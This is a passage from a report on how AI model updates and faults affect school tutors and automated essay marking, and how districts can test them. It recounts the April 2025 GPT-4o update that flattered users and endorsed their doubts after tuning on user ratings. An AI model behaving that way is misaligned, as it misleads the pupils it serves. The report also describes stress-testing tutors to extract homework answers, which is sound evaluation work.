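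The best-documented cases in schools concern changes to features, probably because pupils notice a new button at once but can hardly notice a change in the model's weights.

### A five-year contract on one provider's schedule

Anthropic's schedule is useful for counting model changes because it gives exact dates and because Khan Academy lists Anthropic among the companies whose models may answer pupils using Khanmigo. Suppose a district signed a five-year contract in August 2024 for a tutor built on Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-priced model. A cautious vendor would keep each model until Anthropic retired it and then move to the newest Sonnet, while an eager vendor would adopt every new Sonnet on release.

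| School year | Cautious vendor | Eager vendor |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | Sonnet 3.5 all year | Sonnet 3.5, a new 3.5 in October, 3.7 in February, 4 in May |
| 2025–26 | Sonnet 3.5, then 4.5 from 28 October | Sonnet 4, then 4.5 in September, 4.6 in February, 5 on 30 June |
| 2026–27, to December | Sonnet 4.5, then 5.5 from 30 November | Sonnet 5, then 5.5 in September |
| Changes so far | 2 | 7 |
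| Projected total by July 2029 | About 4 | About 15 |

The projections assume that the present pace continues. Retired Sonnet models have lasted between 12 and 17 months, and Anthropic will not retire Sonnet 5.5 before 28 September 2027. The cautious vendor should therefore face about two more changes. The eager vendor has changed models every four months on average. Neither total includes edits to instructions, filters or features.

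Both of the cautious vendor's changes fell in term time. Anthropic gave notice of the second on 30 September 2026, so a vendor that waited for the email had two months of the autumn term to test a new model and switch. It could have kept most of this work out of term by moving to the newest Sonnet every July, which would have put pupils on Sonnet 4 for 2025–26 and Sonnet 5 for 2026–27. But Anthropic retired Sonnet 4 on 15 June 2026, about two weeks before it released Sonnet 5, so the vendor would have needed Sonnet 4.6 as a stopgap, making three changes instead of two. By mid-June many American schools had finished for the year, but English schools had more than a month left.

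A cautious vendor that updates less often also makes larger changes, because it skips the versions in between. Even a short gap between versions can matter. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had two versions of Claude Opus, released seven months apart, judge the same 183 conference papers. The share rated worth accepting was 52 percentage points lower with the newer version.

The number of forced model changes would differ with another provider, or with the same model bought elsewhere, because Amazon's Bedrock service sets its own retirement dates for Claude. OpenAI used to retire models more slowly. It kept the June 2023 version of GPT-4 running until October 2026, so a three-year contract signed in summer 2023 could have passed without a forced change. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o will have lasted 29 months, and GPT-5 16 months. If that trend holds, contracts signed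 now will go through more models than those signed in 2023. Google's dates are less firm. It listed Gemini 2.5 Pro as safe from retirement only until 16 October 2026, but in September it promised to keep serving the 2.5 models to existing users of its developer service until further notice.

Models can change much faster for schools that buy a chatbot directly. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and had removed it from ChatGPT by 11 March 2026, although developers can keep using it until April 2027. A vendor building on the developer version could run the same model for more than a full school year.

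### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented faulty update reached ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI had retrained GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April staff could see something was wrong. They edited ChatGPT's hidden instructions late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

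OpenAI attributed the model's flattery to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for replies that users gave a thumbs-up, and users tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check.

OpenAI's checks missed the updated model's flattery. The model scored well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. It did not announce the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle. Afterwards it promised to add flattery tests, to let concerns about behaviour block a release, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

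The update applied to ChatGPT, so a tutor pinned to a dated developer version of GPT-4o should not have changed. Pupils using ChatGPT for homework would have got the flattering version, and a tutor that endorses a wrong method harms pupils in a way they cannot easily see. Any vendor that tunes a tutor to pupils' ratings could make the same mistake, because a 13-year-old may well prefer the reply that says the answer is right. The episode lasted about five days, so a school that checked its tutor once a month would probably have missed it.

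### Chrome's "homework help" button

In September 2025, some students who opened a course in Canvas, Instructure's widely used learning platform, found a "Homework Help" button in Google Chrome's address bar. According to Emory University's *What is Google's "Homework Help"?* (2025), Chrome had relabelled its existing button for Google Lens, which searches the web using a picture of the page. On a quiz page, Lens could produce an answer to the question on the screen.

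The Homework Help button came with Chrome 140, released on 2 September, according to D2L, which makes Brightspace, a rival to Canvas. UM Academic Technology's *Information and guidance on Chrome Homework Help* records that the University of Missouri's team learned of the button the day it appeared, warned colleagues the next day, and then wrote to Canvas and an exam-monitoring company to ask what they were doing about it. The Independent reported teachers' complaints that the button appeared inconsistently on course and assessment pages.

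Google told D2L that the button was part of a test to make Lens easier to reach. Several days after a Washington Post reporter asked about the button, Google told him it had paused the test but did not commit to keeping the button off, according to the Post report carried in the AI Incident Database. By 19 September the button was gone from Canvas pages. But The Cheat Sheet's *Google's Cheat Button Is Not Gone After All* quotes a notice from the University of California, Berkeley, warning that students could still get the same help by opening Lens themselves.

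No school had ordered the button in the browser. Even if a district had chosen a tutor that only gives hints, pinned its model version and tested it carefully, pupils could still have clicked the button to get answers.

### Gemini in Google Classroom

In August 2026, Google made a similar change to Google Classroom, a platform that schools choose to use for setting and collecting work. Google says it has more than 150 million users. Its Gemini features had been open only to students aged 18 or over. From 10 August, Google extended them to pupils of all ages whose administrators had already given them access to Gemini. A new tab let pupils ask for help with assignments and generate study guides, quizzes and images. In a notice dated 4 August, Google told administrators that the tab could take one to three days to appear (Google, 2026).

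Google points out that it had announced the plan in June and that administrators could switch Gemini off at any time. Pupils in districts that had already switched it off did not get the tab. However, Jiang (2026), in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*, found an Ohio principal who had learned of the change from a news story. Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group that reviews technology for children, notes that several administrators told the New York Times they found out only afterwards. It also notes that Google had announced the same default for autumn 2025 but did not carry it out, so an administrator who remembered that might reasonably have waited to see whether the plan went ahead.

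Other companies are more cautious. Microsoft's Copilot chatbot is off by default for school pupils, and administrators can turn it on only for those aged 13 or over. Anthropic bars minors from its own chatbot, although vendors such as Khan Academy can use its models in products for children.

On 3 November Google announced a partial reversal. *Google promises to stop doing students' homework for them* (Meltzer, 2026) reports that Gemini in Classroom will be off by default. Where a school turns it on, it will run in Guided Learning, the tutoring mode that pupils used in the Sierra Leone trial. Schools that want no AI, however, will have to give up Google Search. These defaults are a clear improvement. Still, within about three months Google opened a chatbot to children and then changed its default setting and how it would teach. Schools had little part in either decision beyond complaining.

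### Why documented cases are rare

Few other cases involving named school products are public. One concerns ChatGPT Edu, which San Francisco's school district ordered in January 2026. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, eleven days after San Francisco's order was due to start. Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are chatbots that teachers can set up with their own instructions. A class tutor built this way on GPT-4o would have had its model replaced midway through the spring term, after about nine weeks' notice.

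There appears to be no public account of a model change making a named school AI tutor teach worse. That is weak evidence that it has not happened, because almost nobody could detect it.

Ordinary variation between replies can hide an update. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) cites research in which repeated runs of the same reasoning task diverged by more than 20 to 30%, so a teacher who reads a few odd conversations cannot tell whether an update or chance caused them. Pupils also ask different questions each week, which makes it hard to compare logs from before and after a change unless someone sends the tutor the same questions both times. Vendors' live tests make updates even harder to detect, since two pupils in one class may be using different versions on the same day.

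Vendors are best placed to see whether an update has made their system worse, but they have little reason to publicize it. Even Khan Academy, which publishes its test results, reports only on changes it chose to test. When a model provider forces a replacement, the vendor may adopt the new model without comparing it to the old one.

### Why vendors update, and the risk of standing still

When a provider retires a model, the vendor has to update, and providers retire models largely to free computing capacity for new ones. Vendors also update to save money, and schools can share in the savings, as they did when Khanmigo's price fell. But Vinay warns that cutting costs by trimming the text sent to a model, falling back on weaker models or reusing stored replies too freely can make answers less accurate without triggering any alert, and that users usually notice the problem before monitoring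 systems detect it.

Updates can also improve a model, and safety fixes are the most urgent reason to allow them. VentureBeat reported the argument that GPT-4o's training had made it especially prone to flattery, emotional mirroring and reinforcing delusions. If so, restoring the older version in April 2025 reduced the problem without eliminating it, and a school that had insisted on keeping GPT-4o to the end of a long contract would have kept those faults.

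A school also cannot keep using the same model for long on its own. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to customers who want to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but it handles these requests through its sales team, and this option is more likely to suit a large vendor than a district.

Microsoft advises companies to sort their products by risk. It recommends upgrading low-risk products automatically and important ones when the current model version expires. For high-risk or regulated products, it recommends that staff formally certify each new version and then upgrade by hand. Automated marking clearly belongs in the high-risk group. A tutor for children probably does too, because a pupil who needs an explanation is badly placed to judge whether it is wrong.

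Certifying an AI tutor by hand works best with one planned change a year, in the summer, with an exception for urgent repairs. If schools had required 60 days' notice of every change to ChatGPT, OpenAI could not have withdrawn the flattering version of GPT-4o from their pupils in a day.

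## What do updates and faults do to automated marking?

A model update can make automated marking harsher or more lenient for every pupil at once. A fault usually gives a small number of pupils badly wrong marks while the averages look normal. The best-documented faults occurred in American state tests, but the best evidence on updates comes from an experiment with language models, which mark essays differently from the systems used in those tests.

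### How the software marks an essay

State tests mostly use a scoring engine, a statistical program that learns to imitate human markers. People first mark a few thousand answers to one question, and the engine then finds the combination of measurable features that best predicts their marks. The testing company Cambium runs the engine for Texas's STAAR tests. Its features include spelling, grammar, paragraphing, sentence variety and measures of what the answer means, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. Cambium builds separate models for each question.

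The engine marks every answer, and the state then sends some of them to people. About 10% go at random, as a check. People also re-mark answers whose scores look doubtful. These are the tenth with the lowest confidence values (the engine's estimate of how likely a human marker is to agree) and those with many words that were missing from the training sample. If a person has marked an answer, that mark counts. In spring 2024, people marked about 28% of 9.69 million reading and writing answers.

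Fixed rules score some of the answers that no person reads. They give zero to blank pages, refusals, essays of eight words or fewer, and essays that are mostly copied from the passage or mostly in Spanish. In third grade, these rules gave zero to nearly 16% of essays.

Cambium also updated the engine that spring. It had trained its models on answers from earlier years. It retrained them on answers that people had just marked, then re-marked everything, so every machine mark that counted came from the same version.

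A language model can mark an essay without being trained on the particular question. The vendor gives it the rubric and the essay and asks for a score, so it can mark a question a teacher has just written, but there may then be no human marks to compare its scores with. San Diego's Writable is a tool of this kind. Officials in Texas and New Jersey stress that their engines are not generative AI. The difference matters for accountability because a state's engine changes when the state's contractor retrains it, whereas the model behind a classroom tool can change on the provider's schedule.

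### 1,400 wrong marks in Massachusetts

Massachusetts tested an automated scoring engine on nearly 400,000 past answers before using it on live tests, according to the state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019). The engine now gives each essay in grades 3 to 8 its first mark, and people check 10%. Grade 10 essays get one machine mark and one human mark, according to the department's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*.

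In mid-July 2025 a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some pupils' marks did not match their essays, and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, Lowell's assistant superintendent, looked at three of the essays. One mark was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had a score of 0 out of 7, and she gave it 6.

Lowell could raise the problem because the state sends districts preliminary results each year and gives them time to report discrepancies. Cognia, the state's testing contractor, investigated and arranged for the affected essays to be re-marked. The state rechecked the spread of scores in randomly chosen batches of essays and said the matter was resolved in early August. About 1,400 of 750,000 essays had the wrong mark, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, a Boston.com report. The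 department described the cause only as a temporary technical issue. It also said one or two pupils were affected in each of 145 districts, which is puzzling because 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten each.

A random 10% check should have put about 140 of the faulty essays in front of a human marker, but it was a teacher who reported the problem. The check may have missed the fault because it compared averages. Even if all 1,400 essays had lost six points, the statewide average would have fallen by only about 0.01 of a point. Listing every essay on which the engine and the human differ by several points would be a better way to find this kind of fault. Crocker-Roberge thought that checking 10% might not be enough for high-stakes results.

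### The rescoring dispute in Texas

In Texas the dispute is about whether the engine marks too harshly. The state introduced it in December 2023, after a redesign added many more written answers to the tests, and estimated that using only human markers would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. A district can ask for a person to re-mark an answer, and the mark cannot go down as a result. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) puts the fee at $50, which the state waives if the mark rises.

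Dallas sent more than 4,600 answers for re-marking in 2024, and about 43% received higher marks. In 2025 it sent 5,420 tests, and 35% received higher marks. By late July 2025 the state had received about 21,600 requests from all districts and changed 28% of the marks, with some still under review.

These figures do not mean that the engine was wrong a third of the time. Districts choose the cases most likely to succeed, and because re-marking cannot lower a mark, the results leave out every essay that the second marker would have marked lower. Two trained human markers gave the 2024 essays the same score on a given part of the rubric only 60% to 74% of the time, so many human marks would probably rise on re-marking too.

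Of roughly 450 third-grade tests that Dallas submitted for re-marking, 85% came back with higher scores, and nearly 40% gained four points or more on a ten-point scale. Statewide, about 70% of third-grade requests succeeded. Districts presumably pick promising cases in every grade, so selection alone does not explain why third grade stands out. The automatic zeros may be part of the reason, since they were most common in third grade in 2024 and a person who found something to reward could raise a zero by several points. That is a guess, and the state could test it by publishing the re-marking results for those essays separately.

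A group of Texas school districts that doubted the automated marking sued to stop the state from publishing its 2024 A to F school ratings. They lost in the Texas Fifteenth Court of Appeals in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). The state had called testing experts, while the districts had called only school administrators. The court held that re-marking can show whether the engine and a person agree, but not which of them was right. State law did not require human marking, and it left the validity of the tests to an independent committee of experts, which had approved them.

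The court's point about re-marking is sound, but the ruling puts districts in a difficult position. They needed expert analysis to win, and the state and its vendor held much of the data. The majority thought the districts' request, which covered several years of re-marking and score breakdowns, was too broad. A dissenting judge would have let them seek some of the data.

Individual appeals have achieved more. At one Dallas high school, re-marking moved seven pupils from a fail to a pass in English, and some of them avoided a remedial class. In 2025 nearby Arlington ISD made 4,370 requests, after which 935 pupils' scores rose and 39 pupils met graduation criteria. The state did not process the requests in time for the August ratings, so the district appealed again on behalf of its schools. In December Arlington ISD (2025) published a reply in which the state accepted that several campuses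 had "received inaccurate A-F ratings". Six schools gained a letter grade, and CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA* reported that 38 others gained points. The district now routinely requests human review. In 2026 it sent 3,268 answers for review, and 22% received higher scores, according to Arlington ISD.

The state's correction of September 2026 gave credit to about 27,200 pupils after experts reviewed short typed answers and decided, for example, that "ferst" could count as "first". It should not count as an engine fault, because the Texas Tribune reported that the engine had marked none of these answers. The state did the review itself at no charge and updated the affected schools' ratings without an appeal. Arlington's schools had waited about four months for their updated ratings.

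### New Jersey changes everything at once

New Jersey introduced new state tests in spring 2026 under a two-year, $58.7 million contract with Cambium. According to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*, Cambium expected to send about 25% of answers to human markers at another company, Measurement Incorporated. That would be more human marking than the year before, when software alone marked about 90% of essays. But around 2016, every essay received one human and one machine mark, and a second person read any essay where the two marks were far apart. The head of the state's largest teachers' union wants a person to re-read the writing of any pupil who fails.

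The new tests also came with new pass marks, so the results are hard to compare with earlier ones. Newark's English scores fell and its maths scores rose, but Chalkbeat's *State test scores for Newark are out* (2026) warns against reading much into year-to-year changes. If the new engine were harsher than the old one, the published results would not distinguish its effect from a real decline in writing. Even a full investigation may not settle the question. *New York finds no errors in steep reading score drops* (Zimmer, 2026) reports that New York investigated steep falls in reading scores in grades 3 to 5, found no calculation or process errors, and could not identify a specific cause.

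New Jersey kept its growth percentiles, which a uniformly harsher engine would barely affect. The New Jersey Department of Education's *NJSLA-Adaptive and NJGPA-Adaptive Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that they compare each pupil with others in the state who had similar scores in earlier years. If the engine takes a point off everyone, each pupil's place among those peers stays the same. Pass marks are more vulnerable. The state set its new ones after the first tests, so they probably account for some of the engine's harshness in 2026. But if the engine becomes harsher in a later year and the pass marks don't change, some pupils could fail who would have passed before.

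### Severity, and why agreement can hide it

Testing specialists use the term "severity" for how harshly or leniently a marker scores relative to a reference, apart from how well the marker ranks the work. They measure it by averaging the differences between the marker's scores and the reference scores on the same essays.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is the most detailed audit of how severely language models mark. Twelve models from four providers marked 2,377 essays, three times each. The set included 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is marked from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 English essays from an American competition for essay-marking software. Access to one model was lost partway through, so it marked only the Portuguese essays.

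On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest averaged 189 points below. On the English essays, two trained people differed in average severity by at most 1% of the scale, while the gap between the most lenient and harshest models was 15% to 33% of the scale.

Sunkavalli also compared older and newer versions of models from the same company, and severity shifted in all five cases. The table shows each shift on the Brazilian essays, with two measures of agreement before and after. Correlation measures how closely the model's marks rise and fall with the human marks. Weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it penalises large disagreements more heavily.

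| Version change | Shift in average mark (of 1,000) | Correlation with human marks | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

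The correlation with human marks barely changes in any row. Taking 133 points off every essay doesn't change the essays' order or the gaps between their marks, so the correlation stays exactly the same. When Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5, the correlation rose slightly. A vendor could truthfully tell a school that the new version correlates with teachers' marks as well as the old one did, and the school's marks could still fall by an eighth of the scale.

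Kappa does better because it is calculated from the marks themselves. Sunkavalli predicted that severity would shift while kappa held steady, but kappa clearly moved in four of the five cases. It did not clearly move in the fifth, the change to Llama 4, even though that change lowered the average mark by 71 points. Kappa also does not show whether the new version is harsher or more lenient, or by how much, and a school needs to know both to correct the marks.

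The exact shifts are a poor guide for any particular school. All the models ran on Amazon Bedrock, a hosting platform, so the audit cannot separate changes in a model's weights from changes in how Amazon runs it. Sunkavalli also limited replies to 100 tokens (short pieces of text), too few for a model to reason before giving a mark. The shifts also varied with the essays: Sonnet 4.6 was much harsher than 4.5 on the Brazilian essays but slightly more lenient on the English ones. Sunkavalli's finding that every update moved the marks is more likely to apply to a given school than the size or direction of any one shift.

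### A fall in writing that did not happen

Suppose a district uses a language model to mark a practice essay each term, out of 1,000, with a pass mark of 600. In the autumn the tool runs on Sonnet 4.5. The average is 640, and 59% of pupils pass. In February the vendor moves to Sonnet 4.6, as an eager vendor would have done in 2026. In the spring the pupils write exactly as well as before, but the average mark is 507 and only 30% pass. (This assumes that the shift is the one on the Brazilian essays, and that marks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 180 points, about the spread of the human marks on those essays.)

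The apparent fall in scores is 0.74 SD, about twelve times the yearly gain in the Tennessee Khanmigo trial. A pupil who had really improved from 620 to 680 would get 547 and fail. The superintendent might well buy a writing program in response, and if the next version of the marking system were more lenient, the program would appear to have worked.

The district can check the cause by having the new version re-mark the autumn essays. If those marks also drop by about 133 points, the drop comes from the marker rather than the pupils' writing. This test is possible only if someone has kept the essays and thinks to run it.

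### Anchor essays

Preparing the comparison in advance is more reliable. The district picks a set of its own pupils' essays, has trained teachers mark them against its own rubric, and keeps them as anchor essays, a fixed reference for checking the software. At least two teachers should mark each essay, given how often trained markers disagreed in Texas. The software marks the anchors when the district starts using it, then again on a schedule and whenever the vendor announces a change. Marking software is simpler to check than an AI tutor's conversations because each essay gets a numerical mark.

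If the average shifts, the district re-equates, adjusting the new version's marks to match the old scale. The simplest method is to add back the average difference. Sunkavalli simulated this for the change from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, using 100 anchors for each version. The false drop of 133 points shrank to 0.1 on average, and the remaining error was within 13 points in 95% of simulated cases.

A small set of anchors is enough to catch a large shift. Sunkavalli's check compares the two versions' marks on each anchor and tests whether the average difference is bigger than chance would produce. With 20 essays, it caught four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, a 19-point shift in Opus, took about 100 essays to catch reliably.

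A small sample of essays can hide a change in the average mark because a new version does not move every essay by the same amount. In the audit, the differences on individual essays had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the model. Dividing by the square root of the number of essays gives the uncertainty in the average, which is 10 to 23 points with 20 essays and 5 to 10 with 100. A shift has to be about twice the uncertainty to stand out, so a 19-point change is easy to miss with 20 essays.

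The size of shift that matters depends on how the school uses the marks. Texas flags a question for poor performance if the engine's average differs from the human average by more than 0.15 SD. Four of the five version changes would exceed that limit, and the Opus change, at about 0.11 SD, would pass. A school that uses marks only for feedback could reasonably accept a similar limit and keep 20 to 30 anchors, but 100 anchors are safer if marks decide who passes.

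The check also gives false alarms about 5% of the time when nothing has changed. A school that ran it every week of a 40-week year should expect about two, so it should repeat the check before adjusting anyone's marks. Sunkavalli had each model mark every essay three times and averaged the results, which reduces random variation. Newer Claude models no longer let a vendor turn that variation down, so repeated marking is more useful with them. At the audit's average price, marking 100 anchors three times would cost a little over a dollar, and nearly all the expense is the teachers' time.

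The district should also keep the old version's marks on file, because it may not be able to reproduce them later. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 between the Portuguese and English parts of the audit, after the provider restricted it as a legacy model.

### What anchors cannot fix

Re-equating corrects the average mark, but not the software's disagreements with people about particular essays. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays failed under Nova Lite but would have passed on the human marks. Calibration with 100 anchors cut that share to 10%, but another 16% now passed when they would have failed on the human marks, so about one essay in four still got the wrong result. Sunkavalli concluded that none of the models was fit to make pass or fail decisions alone. The EU's AI Act classes that use as high-risk when it steers a pupil's education.

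A single adjustment can also be unfair to some pupils. On two of the four sets of English essays, the models were more lenient with weak essays than with strong ones, and on another set they were more lenient with strong essays. Schools therefore need anchors from across the range of marks, and should check the shift separately at the top and bottom of that range.

Anchors are also unlikely to reveal a rare fault. If a fault affected essays as rarely as the one in Massachusetts did, 20 random anchors would have about a 4% chance of including an affected essay, and 100 anchors about 17%. If the fault was temporary, the school would also have to run the check before the fault ended. Someone therefore has to compare individual pupils' essays with their marks, as the teacher in Lowell did.

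Pupils therefore need a way to appeal that does not depend on a parent's money or a district's persistence. Ben Jones, the principal of the Dallas high school where seven pupils' results changed, thought parents there, most of them on low incomes, were unlikely to risk $50 on a second opinion. The pupils got one because the district took the risk for them. The New Jersey union's proposal, a human reading for every pupil who fails, would meet this need but miss pupils who passed with the wrong mark. Schools should therefore also let any pupil see the marked essay and ask a teacher to read it again.

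## How can a school test a tutor before buying it and check it afterwards?

A school can have adults try to trick an AI tutor before any pupil uses it, then pilot it in some classes while others go without. After buying it, the school can rerun a fixed set of test conversations whenever the product might have changed, much as anchor essays are used to check marking software. The full procedure suits a district or a group of schools better than a single school.

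### Begin with the need

When middle school reading scores stopped rising in Sumner County, Tennessee, the superintendent, Scott Langford, wanted to know whether AI could give pupils immediate feedback and help teachers see who was stuck during a lesson. He told Sequeira that most products "don't really do much that drives any kind of change for students".

Once a district has written down the need, it knows what to measure in a pilot and can ask whether something cheaper, such as ordinary practice software, would meet that need. The school should also write down which lesson the tutor belongs in, how many minutes a week it expects pupils to use it, and what result would lead the school to stop using it.

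### Adults posing as pupils

Leslie Eaves, of the Southern Regional Education Board, a consortium of 16 US states, advises districts to have adults test AI tools before children use them. The adults should log in with pupil accounts, because the vendor's hidden instructions and filters may differ for staff. They should act like pupils who want their homework done. They can claim that the teacher has said the tutor can give the answer, ask for one step at a time until the solution is complete, or insist that a wrong method is right.

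These tests matter because vendors usually demonstrate a tutor with a cooperative pupil, and real pupils often don't cooperate. teachyourselfout's *Microsoft's Study and Learn Whitepaper Review* reports that a former Microsoft engineer got a 1,000-word essay out of the company's Study and Learn tutor in four turns, each a request to make a sentence stronger.

Some testers should write as weaker pupils do, with misspellings and half-finished questions. Janice Mak of Arizona State University told Sequeira about a middle school teacher whose pupils noticed that a pilot tool misread English learners or penalised them unfairly. A few testers should also type a worrying message, such as a mention of self-harm, to check whether an alert reaches the right member of staff and how long it takes. That person should know about the test beforehand.

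### A pilot with a comparison group

Sumner County sensibly tried Coursemojo, an AI tool for literacy lessons, in one sixth-grade classroom for five days before trying it in half of its sixth-grade classrooms. Five days is enough to show whether pupils can log in and whether the tool fits the lesson. The second stage leaves the other classrooms as a comparison group, which a district needs because pupils improve over a term even without the tool. The comparison is fair only if a lottery decides which classes get the tool. Sumner kept Coursemojo, though Sequeira's article gives no test scores from either stage.

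Even a well-run pilot is usually too small to show a gain in test scores. A district would need about 1,600 pupils in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.1 standard deviations, which is more than Khanmigo achieved. Adjusting for pupils' earlier scores might halve that number, but assigning whole classes instead of individual pupils would raise it.

A pilot with 200 pupils should therefore focus on what shows up sooner, above all how much pupils use the tutor. In the Stanford reading trials, nearly half the pupils working alone never logged on, which a school would notice within a fortnight. The school can also give both groups a short paper quiz a week after a lesson, though with so few pupils the result is only a rough guide. The district should decide in advance what counts as success, for example half the pupils reaching 30 minutes a week, because people who have spent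 a term on a pilot tend to find reasons to continue.

### Keeping a set of test conversations

The school uses the adults' best attempts as its regression test, a fixed set of inputs that it runs before and after a change to see the effect. Each test needs more than one message, because many tutors refuse the first request for an answer but provide it on the third. The follow-up messages have to be the same every time, whatever the tutor replies.

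Khanmigo may draw on a pupil's conversations from the past day, so a test run could affect a second run on the same account the next morning. Using a fresh account for each run avoids this. Several accounts are better than one, in case the vendor is trying out different versions on different users. The school should save every reply in full, with the date, the account and the model's name if the product shows it.

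A school should run the set before each term, about once a month, and after any announced change. The monthly run is meant to catch unannounced changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), a paper on managing model updates, cites three bugs in 2025 that made Claude Sonnet 4 perform worse, one of which misdirected up to 16% of requests. Developers would have seen no change of version, so keeping a tutor on a fixed version of the model would not have protected it from these faults.

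Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend testing each update on a fresh set of requests as well as the fixed one. The fixed set becomes outdated as the curriculum and pupils' tricks change, and a vendor that has seen it could tune the tutor to pass it. The school should report the two results separately, because only the fixed set allows a fair comparison with last term.

Scoring the replies takes the most staff time if the test conversations run automatically. A teacher who takes half a minute to decide whether a reply gave the answer away will need about four hours for 500 replies. A language model could score them faster, but it may become stricter or more lenient when its version changes, so a teacher should re-score a sample after each change. Typing 500 conversations by hand would take far longer than scoring them, so the contract should include the vendor's permission to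 run them automatically.

### When 5% becomes 9%

Suppose a district runs 500 test prompts before and after an update, and the number of replies that give away the answer rises from 25 (5%) to 45 (9%). The district has to ask whether chance could explain the rise.

With 500 prompts in each run, the uncertainty in the difference between the two percentages is about 1.6 percentage points. The 4-point rise is 2.5 times as large, and chance alone would produce a gap that big about once in 75 comparisons. The rise is therefore probably real, and its true size is likely between about 1 and 7 points.

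With 100 prompts, the same percentages mean 5 replies and then 9. The uncertainty grows to 3.6 points, nearly as large as the rise, and chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one in four comparisons. The range for the change runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 11.

Because both runs use the same prompts, the district can compare them more precisely by looking only at the prompts whose result changed. But the smaller test still can't reliably show that the new version is worse. In the clearest case, the new version fails on the same five prompts as the old one and on four others. Four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight, as often as four tossed coins all land the same way up.

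Even with 500 prompts, one run on each version would show a clear difference only about 70% of the time if the true rates were 5% and 9%. Running the same 100 prompts five times is a poor substitute, because a tutor that gives way on a prompt once will often do so again, so the repeats add less information than new prompts would.

Even when a change is real, the test results don't identify its cause. The vendor may have switched models or edited the tutor's instructions, or the model provider may have had a fault. The 9% rate also can't be applied to pupils' conversations, because the testers chose prompts to provoke failures.

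### No harmful replies in 3,000 tests

Harmful replies, such as encouragement to self-harm, should be much rarer than spoiled answers, so tests for them usually find none. If a vendor reports 3,000 test conversations without a harmful reply, that result cannot show that the rate is zero.

If one conversation in 1,000 produced a harmful reply, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 conversations would be about 5% (0.999 to the power of 3,000). A clean result is therefore just about compatible with a rate of 0.1%, and higher rates are unlikely. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, in which the highest plausible rate after a clean run is three divided by the number of tests.

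In a district whose pupils have 50,000 conversations a week, a 0.1% rate of harmful replies would mean 50 a week. The true rate may be far lower, and probably is if the testers were deliberately provocative and most pupils ask ordinary questions about schoolwork. But even if only one conversation in 10,000 produced a harmful reply, pupils would get about five a week, and 3,000 tests would find none about three times in four.

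Testers would need 150,000 conversations with no harmful replies to bring the highest plausible rate down to one a week, and no school will run that many. Testing beforehand can catch a tutor that is often harmful, but for rare harm a school has to rely on alerts, logs and people who act on them.

### Compatibility gates

Chishti and colleagues propose a way to turn test results into decisions. The organisation using a model first writes down what the model must and must not do, with a limit for each rule. It then groups its tests by the kind of harm they would reveal and scores each group separately. A compatibility gate compares the scores with the limits and holds back the update for review if any group fails. For a tutor, the rules might look like this:

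| Risk | Test | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer away | Repeated requests for the solution | 35 of 500 replies |
| Accepts a wrong method | Confident but wrong working | 2 of 100 |
| Refuses a proper question | The murders in *Macbeth* | 5 of 100 |
| Misreads some pupils | The same questions in a new English learner's words | No clear gap from the standard wording |
| Fails to alert staff | Staged disclosures of self-harm | None of 20 |

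Scoring the groups separately matters because an update can improve a product overall while making one part worse. Chishti and colleagues tried 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models. Database and login code stayed about as reliable from version to version, but tasks that required a strict data format went wrong more often. A tutor could get better at algebra but give away solutions more often. Their trial was small, they generated the replies by hand, and they acknowledge choosing their limits by intuition.

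If earlier runs show that the old version gives the answer away 5% of the time, an unchanged tutor will exceed the limit of 35 answers given away in about one run in 50. A tutor whose rate has risen to 9% will exceed it in more than nine runs in ten. This works only if the school runs the set several times before the update, because the old version may be gone afterwards. The limit for alerts is much weaker than it looks, because by the rule of three, a tutor with a clean result on 20 staged disclosures could still have a failure rate of roughly one in seven.

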